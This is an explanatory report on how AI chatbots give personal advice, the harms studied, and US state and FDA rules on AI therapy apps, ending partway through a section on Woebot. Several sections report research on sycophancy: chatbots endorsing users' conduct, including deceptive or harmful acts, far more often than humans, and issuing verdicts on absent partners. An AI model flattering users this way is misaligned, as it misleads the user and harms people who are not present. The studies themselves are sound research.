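# Limiting where AI gives personal advice, or changing how it answers

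## How AI advice can do harm, and four ways to respond

Personal advice is an answer to a person's question about what they should do in their own life. "Should I stop taking this drug?" is a request for advice, while "What are the side effects of this drug?" is a request for general information. People have long asked friends, relatives and professionals for advice, and they now bring many of their questions to chatbots, which are programs built on large language models. Some of these questions go to companion chatbots such as Character.AI or Replika, which companies build, or users adopt, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Others go to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answer questions on almost anything. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, found that about 6% of conversations with Claude are requests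 for personal guidance.

Some AI advice does harm. To reduce that harm, lawmakers and companies have tried limiting where and to whom a chatbot may give advice, and changing how it answers.

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot whether her boyfriend is gaslighting her, that is, deliberately making her doubt her own memory, and whether she should leave him. He missed her sister's birthday dinner, and when she complained, he told her he had never promised to come. It is the third time this year. In a bad reply, the chatbot tells her that he is definitely gaslighting her and that she deserves better, and offers to draft a breakup message. This might be right, but the chatbot has only her account, and it would reply the same way if the boyfriend really had never promised. Anthropic uses nearly the same case to illustrate sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users more than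 the facts of their situation warrant.

### Four responses to the same exchange

A scope limit is a rule that bars a system from a use, a topic or a group of users. Whether it would affect the midnight exchange depends on what it bars. A ban on AI therapy probably wouldn't, since the woman has not asked for treatment. A rule against verdicts on relationships would block the reply. A ban on minors would block it only if she is under 18 and the company knows it, which requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing whether a user is a minor, from self-declaration to document checks. For products close to medicine, the limit tends to depend on intended use, the purpose a maker claims for a product, which largely decides whether regulators treat it as a medical device. Every scope limit also risks displacement, the movement of users from a restricted service to another service, to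 a person or to no help at all.

A disclaimer is a notice that the system is an AI, can be wrong or does not replace a professional. A reminder is a disclaimer that reappears during use. With either one, the AI would still give its verdict on the boyfriend, with a line of caution near it.

Referral means directing a user to human help, which ranges from displaying a helpline number to connecting the user with a person. For an ordinary quarrel, the chatbot might suggest a couples counselor or a talk with the sister. If the woman had mentioned that her boyfriend shoved her, a domestic violence hotline would be the obvious choice. Someone has to decide in advance which words should lead to which kind of help, and the system has to recognize those words.

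Behavioral training is further training that changes how a model answers while keeping it available for the use. Under the policy in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), if a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask her questions and weigh the pros and cons with her rather than give a verdict. The woman would still have a conversation, perhaps about what happened the other two times. In prompting, by contrast, a developer places standing instructions ahead of the conversation and leaves the model unchanged. Prompting is quicker and cheaper, and several of the experiments below rely on it, so some caution is needed in applying their results to retrained models.

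The midnight reply is an example of one-sided validation. It can do harm even if every sentence in it is true, and part of that harm falls on a man who took no part in the conversation. A dangerous instruction, such as a wrong dose of a medicine, can do harm in a single message, and a competent professional could spot the error by reading it. Reliance builds over many conversations, each of which may look harmless, until the user hardly asks anyone else for advice. These three harms call for different remedies, and the evidence on them is uneven.

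### Dangerous instructions, and how often people follow advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial that provides evidence on how often a general-purpose chatbot gives dangerous advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that topic, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which was one of the most popular consumer models at the time.

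The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three choices in the model's instructions: an emphasis on safety or only minimal safety wording, concrete actions or general advice, and access to the participant's personal details or none. In the ninth, the control, participants talked with the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report what they had done and how they felt.

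A second model checked every message before a participant could read it. The team had trained this checker on about 6,300 pieces of advice that clinicians, occupational coaches and family counselors had graded for harm. When it flagged a message, the system discarded the text and generated another. The researchers could therefore estimate what participants would have seen without the filter. After reviewing the flagged messages by hand, they judged 0.09% of all model messages potentially harmful, but 22 of the 2,302 participants, just under 1%, would have received at least one such message in a single short conversation.

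The estimate is less certain than its two decimal places imply. The manual review covered only flagged messages, so the count excludes anything the checker missed. The professionals also agreed only weakly about what counts as harmful, with agreement scores from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team dropped the least consistent graders before training the checker.

Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in the rate of harmful messages between the safety-oriented prompt, which told the model to be careful, and the minimal one. Because there were few harmful messages to compare, the trial could have detected only a large effect, so a modest benefit remains possible. The filter, which works on the output whatever the prompt, kept the harmful messages from participants.

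Dangerous advice matters more if people act on it, and most participants said they did. In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies. Giving the model access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the safety and actionability instructions made no reliable difference. Even among participants with problems of very high severity, 62% followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for advice that the researchers' automated graders classed as high-stakes.

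Every participant received something close to a disclaimer and a referral. The researchers told them that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, and gave them details of mental health support at the end of each session. Three-quarters of the people in the advice groups still followed the advice. Every group received the warning, so the study can't show how much the warning reduced that figure.

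Following the advice brought no lasting advantage in well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Roughly 6–8% of participants in each condition got measurably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether the advice was better or worse than a friend's, or than no advice.

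The trial was also limited to one 20-minute session with one model. It relied on participants' own reports of whether they followed the advice, and the researchers did not recruit people in crisis. Much of the public alarm about chatbots concerns prolonged use by people in severe distress, and a trial like this cannot measure the effects of such use.

A scope limit is the most direct remedy for dangerous instructions, since a system that isn't allowed to discuss doses cannot give a wrong one, but it also removes all the sound advice on the same subject. Behavioral training, like a filter, can target the bad messages and leave the rest alone, although an error this rare is hard to train away and hard to measure afterward. Referral helps when the user's message reveals the danger, and a disclaimer helps only if the user then checks the advice.

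Limiting where AI gives personal advice would also deprive people of sound advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with advice-giving experience, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, to judge replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments. GPT-4o, the older model, scored better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. However, the raters judged only the text, and nobody checked whether the advice worked. Also, a question about getting up earlier doesn't involve an absent person, as a question about a boyfriend does.

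### One-sided validation

The main evidence on quarrels comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do, and compared this with human judgments.

On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the gap between models and humans was 48%. The researchers then took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. Overall, the models affirmed users'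 actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, since the way the Reddit posts were chosen makes the human rate on them zero.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect the reader. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, all cases where the crowd had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed the writer's conduct or agreed with the crowd. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and in the other the researchers told some participants that a human had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants rated how strongly they felt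 they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

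The effects compare the sycophantic reply with the non-sycophantic one, in points on a seven-point scale. They are smaller in more realistic settings, and the live chat is the better guide to ordinary use. Even there, one conversation about a real quarrel moved people's sense of being right by a full point. Of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% in the non-sycophantic condition included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

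Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality, reported more trust in the model, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues infer that developers have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy, and that training on users' ratings may well have strengthened it. Feedback from Claude's users gives some support to this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgments or personal decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, these received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

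Telling users that the adviser is a machine seems to lower their opinion of it without weakening the influence of its advice. In the experiment on labels, people who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who believed a human had, but it swayed their judgment of the conflict just as much. The experiment did not test a more specific disclaimer, such as a notice that the chatbot has heard only one side.

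The design of the experiments raises serious doubt about whether flattery alone explains these numbers. They compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving replies making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic with neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic version had not led users to blame the other person more or to take that person's perspective less. This weakens the case that active flattery does the damage. But Cheng and colleagues had also tried neutral replies, and dropped them because readers often took them as quiet approval. If so, a chatbot that merely stops flattering will leave the woman at midnight about as sure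 of herself as before, and training would have to teach it to raise the boyfriend's side.

Experiments also provide little evidence of how common the problem is. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. But in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% showed moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion. The patterns they describe include confident verdicts on people who were not there ("toxic," "narcissistic") and complete scripts for messages to partners, which some users sent and later regretted. These figures measure the potential for harm rather than harm itself. The researchers detected signs of users acting on distorted beliefs, or taking actions they regretted, in far fewer conversations, though that count may be too low because users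 who regret a message have no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

Of the four responses, behavioral training fits one-sided validation best, because the problem is how the model answers. Referral can help if it sends the user to someone who knows both parties. A scope limit would have to exclude all relationship questions, including harmless ones. Even then, quarrels would still come up in conversations that began as something else, such as a request to polish an email.

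### Reliance that builds over many conversations

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. Sharma and colleagues used a scale for reliance and dependency that ranges from habitual checking to being unable to get through the day without the system. A single session cannot show how a user moves along such a scale.

Newer studies follow people for longer and find small shifts toward AI for personal matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) followed 981 people who talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). People assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed, which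 suggests that the shift comes from personal conversation rather than from using ChatGPT in general. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a chatbot give 992 people relationship advice on five consecutive days. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and readier to take its advice with each session, whether or not it had personal information to draw on, and in two of the three groups they became less comfortable asking humans for advice. That study had no group without a chatbot.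 All three studies rely on self-reports, and none lasted longer than a month.

Reliance is hard for all four responses to address, because there may be no bad message to block or correct. A scope limit can keep a whole group, such as minors, away from companion chatbots, if age assurance works. Reminders can interrupt a long session. In August 2025, OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that asks whether it is a good time for a break. For referral, Shi and colleagues propose that once a conversation turns emotional, the system encourage users to contact people they know. Behavioral training could reduce the validation and expressions of affection that accompanied a growing preference for AI in Shi and colleagues' data, but users value much of that warmth. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic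 one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best.

Reliance is also harder to detect. A company can find a dangerous instruction in one message and can often recognize one-sided validation in one conversation, but to see reliance it has to follow the same person's private conversations over weeks. Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single transcripts.

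## Illinois's ban on AI therapy and the state laws that followed

US states set training requirements for psychologists, counselors and other therapists, and can punish people who practice without a license. In August 2025 Illinois extended this licensing system to chatbots through the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, or Public Act 104-0054. The act is a scope limit on therapy alone and applies to users of every age. Some states have since copied its structure, while others have chosen narrower rules about what a company may claim.

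### What the Illinois act bars

The central rule is that no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the rule covers unlicensed people as well as AI. Another firm, Orrick, advised companies that sell health coaching to confirm that their coaches aren't providing therapy (*Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery*, 2025).

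The act's reach therefore depends on what counts as therapy, which it defines as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health." "Improve" is the broadest of these verbs, since the maker of a meditation app could also say that the app improves mental health.

The act separately defines therapeutic communication as any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioral concerns. Its examples include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The term matters only in the rules on how licensed professionals may use AI, so including empathy in the definition does not outlaw sympathetic chatbots. For a company that employs no therapists, the definition of therapy is the relevant one.

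Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, and they remain fully responsible for the results. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing, insurance claims and messages about logistics. Supplementary support covers keeping records and therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data on clients' progress, and finding outside resources or referrals. Before a therapist uses AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive written notice of the tool and its purpose, and agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement, and clients can withdraw their agreement later.

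These professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They also may not let it produce treatment plans or recommendations without their review and approval. The ban on detecting emotions has no exception for human review. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the blogger levon003 suggested that it could prohibit software that infers a client's state of mind from a transcript, and perhaps even ordinary moderation filters in an online community run by therapists. It also contrasts with other states' companion chatbot laws, which require chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

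The law's list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician." Psychiatrists are physicians, so a literal reading would exempt them from the restrictions on AI but also forbid them to offer psychotherapy at all, which the legislature presumably did not intend.

The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help or educational material that is open to the public and does not "purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services." levon003 concluded that spiritual chatbots remain legal and that language models may still write the advice in online support groups. The act's definitions make that doubtful, at least where the advice amounts to therapy. Religious counseling must come from clergy, pastoral counselors or other religious leaders, and peer support from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction,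 so a chatbot cannot provide either. The self-help exemption does not restrict who provides the material, so a software company would most likely rely on it.

### Three products under the same definitions

The act clearly covers an app sold as an AI therapist. The maker advertises therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and the self-help exemption doesn't apply because the app claims to provide therapy. A disclaimer in the app wouldn't obviously help, because the act doesn't excuse companies that disclose that the therapist is a machine.

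A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to classify. Suppose someone in Chicago asks ChatGPT what a panic attack is, then how to get through one that has just started, and finally for a six-week plan of exercises for riding the train again. The first answer is general information, but the plan resembles what a therapist would do for the same person.

The plan arguably breaks the law, because the act forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company could be in breach without claiming to offer therapy. But the definition of therapy also depends on what a service is for, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost everything. The company could also argue that a chatbot open to anyone is an educational resource that doesn't purport to be therapy. It is unclear from the text whether a conversation tailored to one person counts as "materials" or "resources".

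Published readings of the act differ on this point. Orrick first wrote that the act "appears to prohibit" chatbots from interacting directly with end users, but later in the same note limited the prohibition to therapeutic communication with clients in a clinical or professional setting. Fortune (2025) described the Illinois and Nevada laws as bans on products that claim to provide mental health treatment. The narrower readings seem more plausible, because the broad one would make nearly every general-purpose chatbot unlawful in Illinois whenever a user mentioned anxiety, and the exemption for self-help would cover little.

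The remaining case is a chatbot character with a professional title. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes one named "Psychologist," which presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening" and responds to anxious or sad messages with reassurance. Claiming those skills is not a claim to treat anyone, but the name is different, because the act lists clinical psychologists first among licensed professionals and a title in a public menu works much like an advertisement.

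Illinois would probably have a stronger case here than against a general-purpose chatbot, but it would have to decide whom to pursue. On some platforms, a user writes the character and a company hosts it. The act applies to any "individual, corporation, or entity," which could cover the user, the company, or both, and it has no rule for dividing the blame. It also leaves open whether a notice that the character is fictional would be enough.

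### Who enforces the act, and how a breach comes to light

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. It may investigate any actual, alleged or suspected violation, so a complaint from a user or a rival is enough to start an investigation. After a hearing, the department can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The offender has 60 days to pay, and the state can enforce the order like a court judgment. The act does not give users their own right to sue.

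The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. For an app with 10,000 users in Illinois, the maximum penalty would be $10,000 if the department treated the product as one violation, and $100 million if it counted each user separately. The lower figure is trivial for a large company, so how the department counts violations could matter more than the amount the act sets for each one.

The department can find breaches in advertising far more easily than breaches in conversations. Anyone can search an app store for "AI therapist," and a screenshot is good evidence of advertising. Conversations are private, and the act does not require companies to keep records for inspection, test their chatbots or report incidents. An investigator could pose as a client, but a chatbot's answers vary, so one test would show little about what other users receive. The most useful evidence would be a transcript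 from a user who felt harmed, and a user who likes the chatbot has no reason to hand one over.

Relying on complaints also makes the cost hard to predict. For a similar bill, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) described the cost to the state's licensing boards as "unknown, potentially significant," depending on the number of complaints and resulting investigations.

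Two months after the Illinois act took effect, Fortune reported that some apps had blocked access in the state and others had not. Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed available there, and its representative, Stephan, told reporters that much about the law was still "very muddy." According to Newsday, the company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist. It adopted the word after users wrote it in their reviews, so that the app would show up in searches, but later dropped therapy and medical terms. Its website had been describing the panda as an "empathetic AI counselor."

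The blogger levon003 had expected this sort of response. Unable to tell where therapy ends and self-help begins, levon003 thought some products might simply present themselves as interactive self-help. If the department accepts such a change, the company has complied without altering any of its product's replies. To judge the service itself, the department would have to assess conversations, which are harder to inspect than a product's description.

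The act will produce little evidence of displacement, because it doesn't require the department to publish complaints or penalties, or to find out what residents use after an app withdraws. A good estimate would need outside data, such as use of mental health apps and general-purpose chatbots in Illinois and a neighboring state before and after August 2025. People who used Earkick in Illinois didn't have to switch. When an app does withdraw, the most obvious substitute is a general-purpose chatbot, which the act probably doesn't restrict and which many people already have on their phones. Some users would no doubt turn to a friend or a therapist instead, or to nobody.

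### Seven bans, or six laws, or five

Five more states passed laws in 2026, and published counts of the total differ. A map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) showed five states in April. In October, Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), published on an app maker's website, counted six. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) listed seven in November. The table combines these lists with dates and descriptions from Moen and from Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

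| State | In force | Main rule | Ruder | Moen | MultiState |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots are legal, with disclosure and privacy rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI that claims to be a therapist or that developers program specifically for mental health care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
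| Vermont | June 2026 | No AI that delivers mental health services independently | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maine | July 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado | August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on therapists' use of AI | Yes | No | No |
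| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Nearly the same as Illinois | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idaho | 2027 | Companion chatbot law | No | No | Yes |

The sources disagree mostly because they set out to count different things. Ruder counted bans, so Utah is missing. Moen counted laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah's, but left out any statute he could not read on an official site, which may be why Colorado and Maine are absent. MultiState's map predates several of the laws and includes Idaho, whose statute *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) treats as a companion chatbot law. Rhode Island has two dates because Moen gives June 22, 2026 as the law's effective date, while Becker's Behavioral Health gives that as the enactment date and January 1, 2027 as the effective date.

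Even the count of seven bans includes different kinds of rules. Illinois, Rhode Island, Maine, Vermont and Colorado allow only licensed people to provide therapy. Tennessee's law is a single sentence about advertising, and a company that doesn't claim to be a mental health professional does not break it, whatever its chatbot tells users.

Nevada's law falls between these. An AI provider may not state or imply that its system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor, and may not offer a system "specifically programmed" for work that would count as mental health care if a human professional did it. This wording is clearer than the Illinois act's on the question about panic attacks. A general-purpose chatbot isn't specifically programmed for therapy, so its maker is probably safe unless it states or implies that the chatbot is one of these professionals. A character named "Psychologist"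 carries more legal risk because the name implies a profession.

Nevada also restricts how schools use AI. According to Quartz, school staff may use it for scheduling or tidying notes, but they may not give it a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation, compared with $10,000 in Illinois.

Colorado bars companies from marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist, and the chatbot may not imply that confidentiality rules such as HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protect what users tell it, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. Illinois law also makes communications with a licensed professional confidential, and many chatbot users may not know that they lack this protection.

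The states also differ in who can bring a case. Illinois and Nevada rely on state agencies. Maine treats unlicensed AI therapy as an unfair trade practice, which brings it under consumer law. Tennessee's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and Moen, citing the legislature's summary, reports that individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection act. A private right to sue could matter a great deal because the user is often the only person who has the transcript.

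A state can also sue a chatbot company without a therapy-chatbot law. Pennsylvania, which is on none of these lists, has sued Character.AI over characters that allegedly posed as licensed clinicians.

### Utah's alternative

Utah acted before Illinois and regulated mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Its law, HB 452, requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before a person uses it, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell or share users' health information or messages, or use those messages to target advertising. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defense if the state later sues it. The Division of Consumer Protection can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

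Utah's approach keeps the service available, so it should displace fewer users than a ban would. It also protects people from having what they confide to an app sold, which the Illinois act barely addresses. Its weak point is the disclosure, because people who know the therapist is a machine can still take bad advice from it. Most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed the chatbot's advice despite a similar notice.

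The safety policy might do more, because it concerns how the chatbot behaves. Its value depends on what companies put in it and on whether the state checks that the chatbot follows it.

### California's veto and the question of federal preemption

California came close to joining the states with bans. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026, and an early version took its name and main rule from the Illinois act. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, and the California Behavioral Health Association. The board, which licenses several of these professions, took the position "support if amended."

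The digests in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that legislators narrowed the bill's original ban on offering therapy without a license to a ban on advertising or "otherwise purporting to offer" psychotherapy through companion chatbots. Providers of psychotherapy could use AI only for administrative or supplementary support. Legislators also relaxed the rule on emotions. AI could detect a client's mental state if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result, an exception that Illinois does not have.

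According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly voted 74 to 1 for the final bill on August 30, and the Senate voted 40 to 0 for it a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

Other California laws still apply to AI chatbots despite the veto. According to a news report on the Ohio House of Representatives website, a recent California law extends the state's ban on impersonating health care professionals to AI. California also has a companion chatbot law. A company therefore still runs a legal risk there if it presents a chatbot as a licensed psychologist, though offering emotional support without that title carries less risk than it would have under Padilla's original text.

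Federal law could also preempt, or override, state laws of this kind. President Donald Trump has criticized state-by-state regulation of AI and signed an executive order on the subject in December 2025, the Missoula Current reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy as of October 2026. The order did not deter legislators in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, who all passed their laws after Trump signed it.

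### Are licensing rules aimed at the right thing?

The first argument for using licenses is that they make someone responsible. A licensed therapist is identifiable, has met training requirements, owes clients confidentiality and can lose the right to practice for giving dangerous advice. The Illinois act keeps the therapist answerable for whatever AI contributes to treatment. levon003, who has mixed feelings about licensing in general, praised this feature and liked that the act restricts an application of AI instead of the technology itself. States also have long experience with licensing, and legislators can add rules about AI to licensing laws without first deciding how a safe chatbot should behave.

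A chatbot's title can also mislead users, since the word "licensed" gives them reason to assume training and supervision that do not exist. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told the Daily Herald that the deceptive marketing of these tools was "very obvious" and objected that people could find supposedly licensed therapy bots in the ChatGPT store. A rule against false titles costs little to enforce and deprives no one of anything useful, because a chatbot can offer the same help under an honest description.

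Unlike a rule about titles, the broader bans require a licensed professional to conduct therapy, so AI cannot help people who have no access to one. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Padilla's office cited the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots, but it could equally be a reason not to take the chatbots away. Two of the bill's three sponsors represent therapists, who have a financial interest in keeping out competitors, though they may well be right about the risks.

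A more basic objection is that these laws regulate how products are described more than what they say to users. Tennessee's law does so openly. The Illinois act forbids providing therapy under any name, but its self-help exemption depends on what a product purports to be, and advertising is the evidence the department can most easily collect. Earkick's changes in wording show how quickly a company can adjust. Federal medical device rules have a similar weakness because they depend heavily on intended use.

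The objection is strongest for the harms that moved legislators to act. The Ohio House of Representatives page also covers a bill modeled on the Illinois act. Its sponsor, a Virginia legislator named Maldonado, wanted only licensed and trained people to provide therapy, and pointed to recent suicides by teenagers who had talked with chatbots that were not therapy products. A ban on AI therapy might not have applied to any of those conversations. It would not apply to the woman asking about her boyfriend either, or to most of the one-sided validation that Cheng and colleagues measured, because the people in those exchanges wanted an opinion on a quarrel and nobody offered them treatment.

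Regulating labels can be useful because they affect who uses an app and what they expect from it. A person looking for treatment is more likely to open an app called a therapist than one called a panda, and may put off seeing a professional as a result. But a state that wants safer conversations needs rules about the conversations. Wright, a specialist, suggested some federal rules of this kind to Fortune, including limits on addictive design and a duty for companies to track and report users' suicidal thoughts. A company could not avoid either rule by changing the description on its website.

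## Mental health apps and the FDA: Woebot and Tessa

Federal law gives regulators a stronger tool than a rule about titles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the maker of a medical device, which can be software, to show that the device is safe and effective before selling it. This scope limit lasts only until the maker supplies the evidence. But a company can often avoid the requirement by claiming less for its product, as with the self-help exemption in Illinois.

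### How an app becomes a medical device

The FDA first considers a product's intended use, which the agency's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) defines as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. The product is a device if that person or company intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Officials can infer intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. An app can therefore be a device even if its website never mentions depression.

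Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app with breathing exercises for everyday stress would normally be excluded. The FDA also has a policy for low-risk "general wellness" products. Most mental health apps reach the app stores as wellness products, without FDA review.

Other software meets the definition but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to apply its requirements, a practice called enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples include an app that offers patients with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises, and one that sends reminders and motivational messages to people recovering from addiction. The agency describes this as its intention "at this time," so it could start enforcing the rules later.

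The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale. For a device of low to moderate risk, the maker can file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. If no such device exists, the maker can request a De Novo classification, and the FDA may then impose special controls, such as clinical data or particular warnings. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on equivalence to an earlier product.

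By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, and none used AI. Most require a prescription, and each is for a specific condition, such as insomnia.

### One conversation, four claims

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he made a mistake at work and everyone now thinks he is useless. The chatbot asks him to write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, and reword it more fairly. This is a standard exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talk therapy that works on habits of thought and behavior. The table applies the FDA's policy to four hypothetical products that could all have this conversation.

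| What the maker offers | Likely status | Requirement before sale |
|---|---|---|
| A coach for everyday setbacks | Wellness product, not a device | None |
| A daily coping skill for patients with an anxiety disorder | Low-risk device under enforcement discretion | None while the policy lasts |
| A treatment for major depression | Device that needs review | Evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| A general-purpose chatbot with no health claims | Probably not a device | None |

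The second row is the least certain, since the FDA's own example is a set technique and an open conversation carries more risk.

A company that profits from claiming to treat depression should have to show that the claim is true. But the man's distress and the replies he reads are the same in all four rows. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, by OpenAI's count, and that the FDA has never reviewed the products people most often use for mental health.

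### Woebot, an app on both sides of the line

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, founded the company behind Woebot and launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It guided users through CBT exercises for anxiety and other problems in a friendly tone. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups it with chatbots that follow rule-based decision trees. Such a program picks its replies by rules its developers set, so it can't improvise a dangerous sentence, but it also can't follow a user whose problem doesn't fit the tree.

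Woebot had more research behind it than most wellness apps, although much of that research came from the company. In a 2017 randomized trial, college students who used it for two weeks reduced their symptoms of depression compared with students who received only information, according to higemma, a competitor's blog. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the improvement lasts. Woebot Health counted 18 trials in its app store listing, including quick pilots as well as full randomized trials. Its staff later tested a generative version in an exploratory randomized trial (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*).

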